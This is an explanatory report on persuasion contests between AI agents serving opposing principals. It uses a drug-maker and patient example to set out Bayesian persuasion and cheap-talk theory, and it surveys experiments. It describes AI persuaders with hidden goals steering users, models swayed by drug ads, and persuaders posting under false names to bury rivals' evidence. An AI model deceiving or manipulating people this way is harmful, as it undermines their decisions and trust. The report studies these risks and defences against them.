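# Persuasion contests between AI agents that serve opposing principals

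## The parties, the information and the three possible outcomes

A persuasion contest between AI agents is a struggle over what one person believes and does. One party's agent chooses information to send to that person. The person's own agent reads it first and decides what to pass on, what to check and what to add. Each agent works to advance the interests of a different person or organization, called its principal, and the principals want different things from the decision. Economists have long studied similar contests among lobbyists, lawyers and advertisers, and much of their theory still applies when AI agents take those roles. The main open question is whether the person making the decision ends up better informed, no better off than if nobody had written to them, or pulled toward whichever side could spend more.

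### A drug maker writes to a patient

Suppose a patient takes an old, cheap medicine for blood pressure, and a company sells a newer one. The company's AI writes to the patient, citing trials and answering worries common among patients of the same age. The patient's AI reads the message before the patient does.

The company controls the budget, the goal and a good part of the evidence, since it pays for many of the trials. Its agent, the persuader AI, chooses which findings to mention, how to word them, whom to write to and how often. The patient's agent, the filter AI, can block, rank, check or summarize what arrives, but it cannot supply results from trials that nobody ran. The patient is the receiver, the human who forms the belief and makes the decision. Only the patient knows some of the relevant facts, such as which side effects would be tolerable.

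Most elements of this scenario already exist. Only the United States and New Zealand explicitly allow companies to advertise prescription drugs to consumers, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. US spending on such advertising rose from $6 billion in 2016 to over $10 billion in 2024. These advertisements rarely quantify a drug's benefits.

AI models that read such advertising can be influenced by it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models the same 33 clinical cases, with or without a clearly labeled drug advertisement placed just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. In four cases they went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. In a subset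 of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement. The models were consumer products that had not been built as filters, so a purpose-built filter might well do better. Still, the result shows that putting an AI between the advertiser and the patient does not by itself remove the advertiser's influence on the decision.

### Beliefs, messages and signals

The patient starts with a prior, which is the probability they give to a claim before seeing a message. Say the claim is "the new drug is better for me" and the prior is 30%. A report on a relevant trial then arrives. If the new drug really is better for such patients, the report comes out favorable 80% of the time. If it is no better, the report comes out favorable 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a favorable report is the first figure divided by the second, so 80/20, or 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising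 a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. A favorable report multiplies these odds by 4, giving 12 to 7, so the posterior (the patient's probability after the message) is 12/19, or about 63%. An unfavorable report has a likelihood ratio of 20/80 and lowers the probability from 30% to about 10%. If the patient minds both possible mistakes equally, they should switch drugs whenever the posterior is above 50%. They should therefore switch after a favorable report and stay on the current drug after an unfavorable one.

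The same message can deserve different weight depending on the process that produced it. Economists therefore analyze the signal, the rule that sets how likely each message is in each state of the world. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) sets out the order of moves in the standard model, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The sender publicly commits to a signal. The state of the world is then settled, the signal produces a message, and the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action that looks best.

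Suppose the persuader AI makes half of the unfavorable reports look favorable, by finding a flattering subgroup or an easier comparison, and the filter AI does not catch it. The patient then receives a favorable report 90% of the time when the drug is better and 60% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.5, and a favorable report now justifies a posterior probability of only 39% that the drug is better.

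The tampered signal is the honest one with noise added. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell proved that if one signal can be turned into another by adding noise, every decision maker who understands the signals does at least as well with the original, whatever their prior and whatever they care about. Conversely, if all such decision makers do at least as well with one signal as with another, the second is a noisier version of the first. Economists call the first signal more informative in Blackwell's sense.

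Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. For example, one test might never pass a useless drug but fail half of the good ones, while another passes every good drug but also half of the useless ones. A patient who is more worried about a pointless switch would prefer the first test, and one who is more worried about missing a cure would prefer the second. So an analyst often can't call one contest "more informative" than another without specifying for whom and for which decision.

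### Measuring the outcomes

A contest leaves the receiver better informed if it leads to better decisions by the receiver's own standard. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures this by the receiver's average score under a utility function, which assigns a score to every combination of action and true state. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor wants the best treatment for her patients and consults several AI models, each biased toward one company's drugs. The paper compares her score with the one she would get from a single adviser who fully shared her aims. The other natural benchmark is her score with no advice at all, and a contest can leave her anywhere between the two benchmarks or below both.

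Neutralization means that the opposing efforts cancel, and the receiver decides about as well as with no messages. This can do harm by destroying information. If the honest report would have helped the patient and tampering makes it useless, the patient loses that help, and both sides have spent effort on the contest.

A resource shift moves decisions, or average beliefs, toward the better-resourced principal whatever the truth is. Researchers can measure it by holding the truth fixed, changing which side has more resources, and checking whether the receiver's choices change. The total number of patients who switch is not enough to identify a resource shift, because accurate news about a good drug also makes people switch. In a resource shift, switching rises both among patients the new drug would help and among those for whom it is no better.

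The drug example gives these figures, if the share of dressed-up reports stands for how far the company's AI outclasses the patient's:

| What reaches the patient | Switches if the new drug is better | Switches if it is no better | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Honest report | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A tenth of unfavorable reports dressed up | 82% | 28% | 75% |
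| Half dressed up, and the patient knows it | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Half dressed up, and the patient does not know it | 90% | 60% | 55% |

Light tampering produces two outcomes at once. The patient is better informed than under silence and chooses correctly 75% of the time instead of 70%. The company also gains, because in both states of the world the patient is more likely to switch than under honest reporting. Checking only for patient benefit or only for bias would miss one of these outcomes.

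The effect of heavy tampering depends on what the patient understands. A patient who knows how the reports are produced ignores them, so the contest has no effect, while one who takes them at face value does much worse than with no reports at all. Averaged over all possible messages, the first patient's posterior equals the prior, 30%, as it does for any receiver who knows the signal and follows Bayes' rule. The second patient's average belief rises to about 47%. A lasting drift in average beliefs toward the richer side is therefore a sign that people are misreading the evidence, though their decisions can shift even when they read it correctly.

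Experiments differ in which of these outcomes they can detect. In the Mount Sinai study, the model's recommendations often shifted between treatments that were all clinically appropriate, and Shryock reports no clear increase in recommendations of plainly inferior drugs. The effect was therefore small when measured by clinical quality, but considerable when measured by which company's drug the model picked. The study did not track prescriptions or costs, so its results would not reveal whether a patient paid more for an equivalent drug.

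*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which an AI with a hidden goal tried to steer their decisions, sometimes while a second AI privately warned them. Steering worked 65.4% of the time without the warnings and 30.4% with them. When the first AI was honest and helpful, the warnings cut the share of people who took the sensible decision by 8.6 percentage points. This second measurement is needed because a filter that rejected everything would score perfectly on the first. But the hidden goal was always bad for the user, such as hiring the weaker candidate or buying a fund with high fees, so anyone who was steered also decided badly. An experiment with this design cannot detect a contest that both informs people and biases their decisions.

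### What loyalty does and does not secure

In this report, an AI agent is loyal if it tries to advance only its own principal's interests, as that principal would judge them. A filter AI that takes a commission from the drug maker is disloyal. A filter AI that is swayed by an advertisement without noticing may be fully loyal but not capable enough. A loyal agent also need not be fair to outsiders. A loyal persuader AI will mislead the patient if that serves the company and nothing stops it.

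A patient may ask for something that would not serve them, as when someone tells their AI to pass on only encouraging news. An agent that obeys every passing wish will reproduce its user's mistakes, which an opponent can plan around, but one that overrules those wishes has begun to decide what the user ought to hear. Most models in this field avoid the problem by assuming that the receiver's interests are fixed and known to the filter.

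Even with that settled, having two loyal agents does not determine the outcome. The company's AI and the patient's AI are both loyal in every row of the table above, but the rows differ in how much tampering gets past the filter and whether the patient takes it into account. How much gets past depends on skill, computing power and who paid for the trials.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) considers a world in which everyone has an AI aligned to them personally. Corporations and states will have their own AIs too, and will be able to pay for far more computation. A person suing a large company today already faces better lawyers, but those lawyers think with human brains, and one person can sometimes outsmart them. Kulveit doubts that this would hold for a cheap personal model facing a corporation's best model running at full expense. He adds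 that a company's many agents can easily share information and strategy, while the agents of a million separate customers would struggle to. He is fairly tentative, since there is still no theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the outcome, and he thinks personal AIs would help at the margin.

### Gradual disempowerment and strategy-stealing

Kulveit's essay belongs to a wider debate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because those systems need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, these systems need people less, and people's deliberate control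 over them weakens too. The paper argues that aligning each AI with its own user would not be enough, because competition could still push the whole system away from what people want. As a partial remedy, it recommends AI delegates that represent people faithfully.

Persuasion matters to this argument because votes and purchases give people control only if the beliefs behind them are in some sense their own. If filters leave citizens better informed, elections and markets might keep working long after people have stopped doing most of the labor. If the side with more resources wins instead, people would still vote and buy things, but the richer side would decide how they did so.

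The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. It considers a third scenario, in which everyone loses out despite aligned AI, roughly a tenth as likely as either of those. It expects that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that disaster was coming and would have every reason to coordinate against it. It also suggests that many failures of political oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI actively representing their interests. Kulveit directly disagrees, and the dispute is mainly about what happens when a modest loyal agent meets a much stronger one. The post is less confident in one passage, which imagines people gradually ceasing to want an AI that tells them the truth. Even if the post is right, ordinary citizens could still lose out, because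 a concentration of power among a few humans would also count as a resource shift.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason for optimism. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that they are at no disadvantage because they could use any winning plan their opponent could. Christiano assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources and aligned AI could use a matching one and gain about as much. Under this assumption, humans who began with 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

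Persuasion may be an exception. When the contest is over money or territory, copying a rival's method gets you a similar share. The drug maker's method is to influence the patient's mind, and the patient gains nothing by influencing the drug maker's in return. The patient needs a defense, and nobody has shown that defending a mind takes about as many resources as attacking one. It is also unclear whether influence lost this way can be won back, because a person whose aims have changed may no longer want it. Kulveit makes a related complaint, that economic approaches to the problem ignore where human preferences come from. This complaint is also a problem for the definition of "better informed", which takes the receiver's own standard as given.

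Even where strategy-stealing works, it gives each side influence only in proportion to its resources. A patient with a thousandth of the company's means would have about a thousandth of its influence. One worry is therefore that persuasion rewards wealth about as much as other contests do, and another is that it rewards wealth more. Evidence for one need not support the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) treats access to the most persuasive systems as one of the main unknowns in predicting their effects on society.

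## One persuader facing a rational receiver

This section considers a receiver who has no filter AI but has perfect judgment. She knows who is trying to persuade her, what they want and how they chose their evidence, and she applies Bayes' rule without error. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader can often still sway her without lying.

### The prosecutor and the judge

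In this model, the sender publicly commits to a signal in advance and must pass on its message unaltered. He and the receiver share a prior, and if two actions look equally good to her, she chooses the one he prefers.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Her prior probability of guilt is 30%. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full result.

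The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always produces a "guilty" report when the defendant is guilty, and produces one with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get a "guilty" report. The judge knows this, so after a "guilty" report she puts the probability of guilt at 30 in 60, which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60 people.

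The judge is right about 70 of the 100 defendants: the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She would have been right about the same number if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has raised convictions from 0 to 60 without changing the judge's accuracy.

The patient in the drug example has the same prior and threshold. Suppose the company can't redesign the trial but can choose what share of unfavorable reports to present as favorable, and the patient knows that share. The company's best choice is one in five. The patient then switches about 50% of the time, up from 38% with honest reports, and chooses correctly 70% of the time, the same as with no report.

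### Why average beliefs stay put while actions move

The judge's posterior is 0 after an "innocent" report and 0.5 after a "guilty" one. Weighted by how often each report arrives, these average to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is her prior. This has to happen. The reports sort 100 defendants into two piles, and her belief about each pile is the share of guilty people in it. However the prosecutor sorts them, there are still 30 guilty people in total. In symbols, for messages *m*:

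Σ P(*m*) × P(guilty | *m*) = P(guilty)

No sender can make a Bayesian receiver more convinced on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction. For any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it.

Actions are easier to steer than beliefs because they don't move in proportion to beliefs. The judge acquits whether the probability of guilt is 30% or 0%, so lowering it from 30% to 0% doesn't hurt the prosecutor. He concentrates as much bad news as he can in the cases he would lose anyway, which lets him raise the probability of guilt in the rest exactly to the threshold for conviction. If the judge instead set a fine proportional to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor cared only about the average fine, no investigation would help him.

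There is a picture that solves the general problem. Plot the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief, then stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph. The height of the string above the prior is the most the sender can get from any signal, and the points where the string touches the graph on either side are the beliefs he should induce. Economists call this concavification. Formally, if v̂(μ) is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ, the string is the concave closure

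V(μ) = sup { z : (μ, z) ∈ co(v̂) }

where co(v̂) is the convex hull of the graph, meaning every point one can reach by averaging points on it. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when V is above v̂ at the prior.

For the prosecutor, v̂ is 0 below a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. Its concave closure V rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5 and then stays flat, so V(μ) = 2μ up to the threshold. This gives the 60% conviction rate at a prior of 0.3, and would give 20% at 0.1 and 90% at 0.45. In general, the sender does best by revealing nothing if v̂ is concave and everything if it is convex.

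Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who funds studies to sway a politician. He pays for a fully revealing study or for none, depending on how closely his preferred policy tracks the truth. Real industry-funded studies, however, often favor the industry. This may be because their audience is not fully rational, but the lobbyist may also be unable to commit, or have different payoffs from those in the model.

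### Taking commitment away

The prosecutor's scheme depends on his reporting "innocent" in 40 cases where he would rather say "guilty". If nothing holds him to the scheme and the judge can't check his reports, he will say "guilty" every time. She will then ignore him and acquit everyone. Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to verify cheap talk.

Cheap talk can carry some information when interests partly overlap. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classic model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to guess it, and the sender wants her guess to be too high by, say, 0.12. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the number is below or above 0.26. She then guesses the midpoint of that range, 0.13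 or 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 would like her to guess 0.38, which is equally far from both, so a sender who sees a lower or higher number has no reason to lie. If he wants her guess to be only 0.01 too high, he can credibly tell her which of seven ranges the number is in.

The result is very different when the receiver can check the evidence. Suppose the prosecutor can withhold proof but can't fake it. He will always show proof of guilt when he has it, so the judge can treat silence as a sign of innocence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the general argument, called unraveling, in 1981. The seller of the best product proves its quality, the seller of the second-best then has to do the same so that buyers don't group it with worse products, and so on until every product's quality is known.

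| What the prosecutor can do | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present no evidence | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Say anything, unchecked | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Withhold proof but not fake it | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Commit to the best signal | 100% | 43% | 70% |

The judge does best when the prosecutor can't lie and can't commit. So commitment doesn't always help the receiver, even though it makes messages more trustworthy.

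Unraveling can also fail when the receiver has only a few options, as Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. Suppose a drug's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the patient will switch to it if she expects at least 60. The company can truthfully say "quality is at least 20". The average quality above 20 is 60, so she switches. A company with a drug of quality 95 has no reason to say more, since she already switches. In one equilibrium, she switches 80% of the time, compared with 40% under full disclosure, and gains nothing on average from the information. The company does as well as it could with full commitment, and a filter AI that checked only whether the claim was true would let it through.

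Commitment can also be partial. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, suppose that the sender's announced rule produces the message with some probability, and that otherwise he learns the truth and writes what he likes. With the prosecutor's numbers and unverifiable messages, that probability must be at least 4/7, or about 57%, for him to get the full benefit of commitment, a 60% conviction rate. The judge will tolerate a false "guilty" in at most 3/7 of innocent cases. If the prosecutor can cheat more often than that, a "guilty" message no longer persuades her. If he can cheat less often, he can make the announced rule stricter to compensate and still get 60%.

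An experiment tested the theory on 384 students in New York, using colored balls in place of defendants. As predicted, more commitment made communication more informative when senders could lie, and less informative when they could hide information but not lie. But some senders who could commit behaved as if they could not. An AI persuader that can calculate its best rule may not make this mistake, in which case the experiment understates how much commitment would help it.

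### Secret trials and unknown priors

Even a sender who reports one study honestly may be running others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits to a public experiment but can then run more in private and publish only the results he likes. The prosecutor's signal still works in this setting, because a judge who thinks guilt is 50% likely already convicts, and the prosecutor has nothing more to gain. But a signal may stop working as well when the receiver has more than two actions. For example, a doctor might order no boxes of a drug if it is probably bad, two if she is unsure and three if it is probably good. While she is unsure, the company can secretly run a conclusive trial and publish it only if the drug is good. A doctor who suspects this will take the lack of a published trial as bad news, so the original study persuades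 her less.

The problem arises only when the receiver doesn't know how many extra experiments the sender could run. If she knew the number, he could publish that many and prove he was hiding nothing. She probably wouldn't know the number for an AI persuader that can reanalyze the same data thousands of times. Registration rules help with trials, but compliance is poor. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only about 41% of trials due to report to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year.

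The sender also needs to know the receiver's prior. The prosecutor aims to raise the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50%, so if her prior is really 29%, his "guilty" report raises it only to 48.8% and she acquits everyone. A cautious prosecutor would leave a margin. If he reported "guilty" in 1/3 of innocent cases instead of 3/7, he would persuade any judge with a prior of 25% or more. A judge with a 30% prior would then be right 77% of the time instead of 70%. In this example, the receiver makes more accurate decisions because the sender is unsure of her prior, and an AI that has studied her closely can remove that benefit.

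The receiver's outside information creates a similar margin. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that after a "guilty" report, even a little extra evidence would help the judge, which leaves an opening for a rival sender or a filter AI. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers a sender who can't see the receiver's other sources and must learn about them only from her actions over many rounds. A company whose AI writes to the same patients every month and sees who switches is in roughly this position.

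### What could bind an AI persuader

Papers differ on which of these models fits AI. Hasani Balyani and colleagues choose cheap talk, because a language model writes after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) treats training as the commitment, because developers reward a model for text that people rate highly, which shapes its output into a fixed policy for moving those people's beliefs.

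The second view seems to overlook that commitment requires the receiver to know the rule. Training may fix the rule, but the company can change the model or its instructions overnight. Still, AI could make commitment easier than it is for people. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) describes a signal as an algorithm that takes in the state of the world and outputs a message. A frozen model with frozen instructions is such an algorithm. A company could in principle give a copy to an auditor, who would test it on invented trial results, record what it writes and check that the company is using the same version. The company could still choose which real trials to include in the model's input.

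A weaker check is to count messages. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) assumes that the receiver can't see the sender's rule but can see how often the sender sends each message, so the sender can cheat only in ways that leave those totals unchanged. The prosecutor would have no reason to cheat this way, since he wants convictions and doesn't care which defendants are convicted. An auditor could collect such totals for an AI that writes to a million patients, but the check would work less well if the company profited more from some patients than from others.

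### Language models in persuasion games

Researchers have started testing language models in these games, and the results depend partly on the model. *Information Bargaining* (2025) reports tests of five models on 62 persuasion settings with known theoretical solutions. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the theory well enough for the researchers to use them further. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

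Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role in the Crawford–Sobel game. Theory predicts vague messages, but the models mostly stated the true number plus their bias, which a receiver who knows this habit can subtract. When told how many ranges to use, the reasoning models often named a correct range, so they could play strategically when prompted. But the receiver was a statistical program already fitted to the models' messages, and vagueness would have lowered the models' scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show what they would do if vagueness raised their scores.

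In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 argued for contested claims to other models. Three rounds of argument moved a small Llama model 1.27 points up a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 for a single message. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model for successful persuasion, which raised its average three-round gain against the same Llama model from 0.21 to 0.38. During training, the smaller model saw the true state before writing and was not committed to a signaling rule, so this was closer to cheap talk than to the prosecutor's problem. One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved a small Mistral model 1.48 points, more than six times as far as the Llama model, which suggests that much of the gain came from how the receivers reasoned.

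*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a game much like the prosecutor's from the records of London's Old Bailey court. Large models playing the court followed Bayes' rule moderately well, and small ones less so. The researchers then trained small models as persuaders against simulated courts, some of which clung to their priors or overreacted to evidence. These persuaders shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than ones trained only against Bayesian courts.

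## Two persuaders with opposed aims

The prosecutor who wins 60 convictions from 100 defendants faces no opponent. Adding one can still fail to reveal the truth, even to a listener who hears both sides and reasons perfectly. Economists have worked out how this can happen, and when two opponents will instead reveal the truth by exposing what each other hides, as people often hope they will.

### When each side can prove its facts

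The classic analysis is Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), which covers persuaders who can give a decision maker verifiable information. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between persuaders may be unnecessary if the decision maker thinks strategically, knows which facts might exist and knows what each party wants, because unraveling then forces even a lone persuader to reveal everything. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the facts. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge.

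In the drug example, the company might send the patient three favorable trials and leave out two unfavorable ones. A patient who doesn't know the other two exist can't treat their absence as a warning. But if the maker of the old medicine also writes to her, it will send the missing two, and she won't have to guess what the first company left out.

This argument holds only if every important fact is known to someone who gains from revealing it. If both drugs cause the same side effect, neither company has much reason to mention it. The patient must also be able to judge the evidence once she has all of it, and sending it must cost the companies little.

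### The theorem on competition in persuasion

Milgrom and Roberts take the facts as given, but in the prosecutor's problem the persuader also chooses which tests to run to find them. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) added more senders to such problems and found that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. They also showed that competition never leaves the receiver with less information than collusion would, whatever the senders want, if and only if the available signals meet a certain condition.

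The condition is that each sender, acting alone, can bring about any outcome more informative than what the others reveal. No sender can take information away, since the receiver still sees everyone else's evidence. So an outcome can last only if no sender would prefer a more informative one. Unlike colluding senders, who can agree to withhold information, competing senders can't rely on each other to do so.

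"More informative" is used here in Blackwell's sense, and many pairs of outcomes can't be ranked that way. The theorem therefore rules out a loss of information but doesn't guarantee a gain.

The condition holds in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), where senders can run any conceivable test at no cost. A sender can make his test depend on a rival's result, for instance by testing only the defendants for whom the rival's test came back positive. The receiver sees which tests each sender ran, and the senders can prove their results.

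In this setting there is a simple way to find every equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Recall the graph of a sender's payoff v̂ against the receiver's belief μ, and the string V stretched over the top of it. A sender is content to leave a belief alone only where the string touches the graph. With several senders, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when every belief it produces satisfies

v̂ᵢ(μ) = Vᵢ(μ) for every sender *i*

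### Adding a defense lawyer

Suppose the prosecutor now faces a defense lawyer who wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge still convicts if the probability of guilt seems to be 50% or more. The prosecutor would not add evidence if the judge's belief was at 0%, which no evidence can change, or at 50% or more, which already gets him a conviction. The defense lawyer would not add evidence if it was below 50% or at 100%.

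| Judge's probability of guilt | Prosecutor | Defense lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Above 0% but below 50% | Adds evidence | Leaves it alone |
| From 50% to just below 100% | Leaves it alone | Adds evidence |
| 100% | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |

Only 0 and 1 pass both tests as probabilities of guilt, so the judge learns whether each defendant is guilty. She convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

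The prosecutor's original scheme fails once the defense lawyer can respond. It left the judge with 60 defendants, each with exactly a 50% probability of guilt, of whom 30 were guilty. The defense lawyer can respond by proving that a few of them are guilty. Suppose he commissions a test that conclusively identifies 4% of the guilty and gives no result for anyone else. The test identifies about one of the 60. The probability of guilt for each of the others drops to 49%, so the judge acquits them.

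The prosecutor can reply with a test that conclusively clears 4% of the innocent. That brings the remaining group back to 50% guilty and raises convictions to about 59. Each reply settles a few cases for good, and one of the lawyers will always want to reply while any case is open.

The prosecutor wants to keep his 60 convictions, and the defense lawyer would prefer no investigation at all, because the judge would then acquit everyone. Neither is trying to inform the judge, but each can block the other's preferred outcome only by adding evidence.

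In this model, a side can't shift the outcome by using greater resources to hire more lawyers. A single defense lawyer would get the same result against fifty prosecutors as against one, because the result depends on whether anyone would add evidence to an uncertain case. This conclusion depends on evidence being free.

### Opposed senders with independent evidence

Rival companies usually commission separate studies, and neither can adjust its study in response to each of the other's results. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, therefore let each sender's evidence depend on the truth but not on the other senders' results. They assume a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. With two possible states of the world, they prove that the receiver learns the true state in every equilibrium unless all the senders are indifferent to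 what the receiver learns.

The zero-sum assumption covers more cases than it seems to. A game counts as zero-sum if the receiver has only two actions, the senders care only about which one she takes, and at least two senders prefer different actions. This includes the two lawyers, as well as two companies competing over whether a patient switches drugs.

The proof relies on each side's ability to reveal everything. Neither side will accept less than it would get from full disclosure, and because their payoffs have a fixed sum, neither can get more. If some uncertainty remained, one side would do better than under full disclosure at some of the receiver's beliefs, and the other would do worse. Ravindran and Cui show that at least one side could then use a test with occasional near-conclusive results, much like the defense lawyer's, to produce more of the beliefs that favor it. That side would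 do better overall than under full disclosure, which is impossible in equilibrium.

If the senders' payoffs change linearly with the receiver's belief, as when a judge sets a fine proportional to the probability of guilt, neither sender has an incentive to reveal the truth. Ravindran and Cui regard this as a rare special case. When there are many possible states and only a few actions, the receiver might not learn the exact truth, but she almost always learns enough to choose the right action. If the senders' interests are nearly but not perfectly opposed, every equilibrium still reveals almost everything.

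The result can fail when the senders have very few tests to choose from, and even zero-sum competition can then reduce what the receiver learns. But a version of the result still holds if each side has only one kind of test and can repeat it as often as it likes, as when a company can choose only the size or number of its trials.

A company may also be able to produce evidence only about its own drug. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyzes senders who compete for a receiver's business by disclosing information about the quality of their own proposals. Each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. If the patient is choosing between two drugs, how much the patient learns may therefore depend heavily on whether each company can also test its rival's drug.

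### How an extra persuader can destroy information

Gentzkow and Kamenica's result with unlimited tests also assumes that senders can correlate their evidence in any way, choose simultaneously, and don't randomize. Li and Norman (2018) show by example in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* that if any one of these assumptions fails, adding a sender can reduce the information revealed.

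The failure of simultaneous choice is the easiest to follow. Li and Norman (2019), in *Sequential Persuasion*, give a case with three actions that also works for the drug example. Patients keep the old medicine if the probability that the new drug is better for them is below 1/3, try the new drug for a month if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and switch outright if it is higher. They initially put this probability at 80%.

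A clinic earns money from supervising the trial months. It likes a trial month best, an outright switch second and the old medicine least. Acting alone, it identifies 40 of every 100 patients as certain to do better on the new drug. The other 60 then have exactly a 2/3 chance of doing better on it, and they agree to a trial month.

Suppose an insurer now speaks after the clinic. The insurer likes an outright switch best, the old medicine second and a trial month least. If the clinic leaves any patients willing to try the drug for a month, the insurer will release evidence that persuades some of them to switch outright and the others to stay on the old medicine. The clinic would rather see everyone switch than risk that, so it tells the patients nothing useful, and all 100 switch based on their prior beliefs.

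These patients have lost information but are no worse off, because the clinic had left the 60 exactly indifferent between a trial month and a switch. A patient with some evidence of her own might well have lost welfare too. If the insurer has to speak first, it reveals everything, since otherwise the clinic would steer patients into trial months. Patients also learn everything if the clinic and the insurer choose at the same time, according to the belief-by-belief test.

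The theorem also fails when the senders' evidence is independent. A sender who can't make his test depend on a rival's result can still add information, but he can't produce every more informative outcome, and the one he prefers may be among those he can't produce. Ravindran and Cui show that directly opposed senders usually reveal everything even then. The danger is therefore greater when interests conflict only in part, as they do between the clinic and the insurer.

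Randomizing has a similar effect. A sender who doesn't know which test his rival will run has to pick one that works tolerably against every test the rival might choose, so he can't tailor it to any one of them. In one of Li and Norman's numerical examples, two senders who move at the same time and randomize reveal less than they would by taking turns. When senders don't randomize and there are only two states, taking turns never reveals more than moving at the same time.

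All of these examples assume that nobody can remove information. *Babel* (Kwiek, 2025) studies election campaigns and other public debates in which the receiver can't tell who sent which message and some senders may gain by sabotaging the shared message. A persuader AI that writes under many false names might be able to do the same by making a rival's honest reports hard to distinguish from its own.

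Li and Norman also show that adding a sender who speaks before all the others never makes the outcome less informative. The truth comes out in any order of speaking if, at every belief that leaves the receiver uncertain and indifferent between two actions, at least one sender would rather she knew everything. A receiver who can choose her advisers could pick them to meet this condition.

In Li and Norman's model, long exchanges of rebuttals do little, because a sender can put all his evidence into his last reply. As an example of a real dispute, they cite the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which the two sides' economists analyzed the same data with different statistical models and came to vastly different conclusions. The judge in their theory knows exactly how much each analysis is worth, but a real judge may not, and then a second expert may just add to the confusion.

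Sequential persuasion can destroy information, but some laboratory evidence suggests that competition helps even when senders take turns. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared a lone sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The lone sender used a noisy signal and the receiver followed its recommendations, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory predicts. The two competing senders revealed more in total.

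### Competition among misaligned AI advisers

Collina and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. Several developers release models, and each wants to influence what a user does. Each developer fixes in advance how its model will respond to any conversation, much as a company trains a model and then deploys it. The user knows how the models behave. She questions them over several rounds, forms a belief and takes the action that looks best to her. The models all have the same information, and she may have information they lack.

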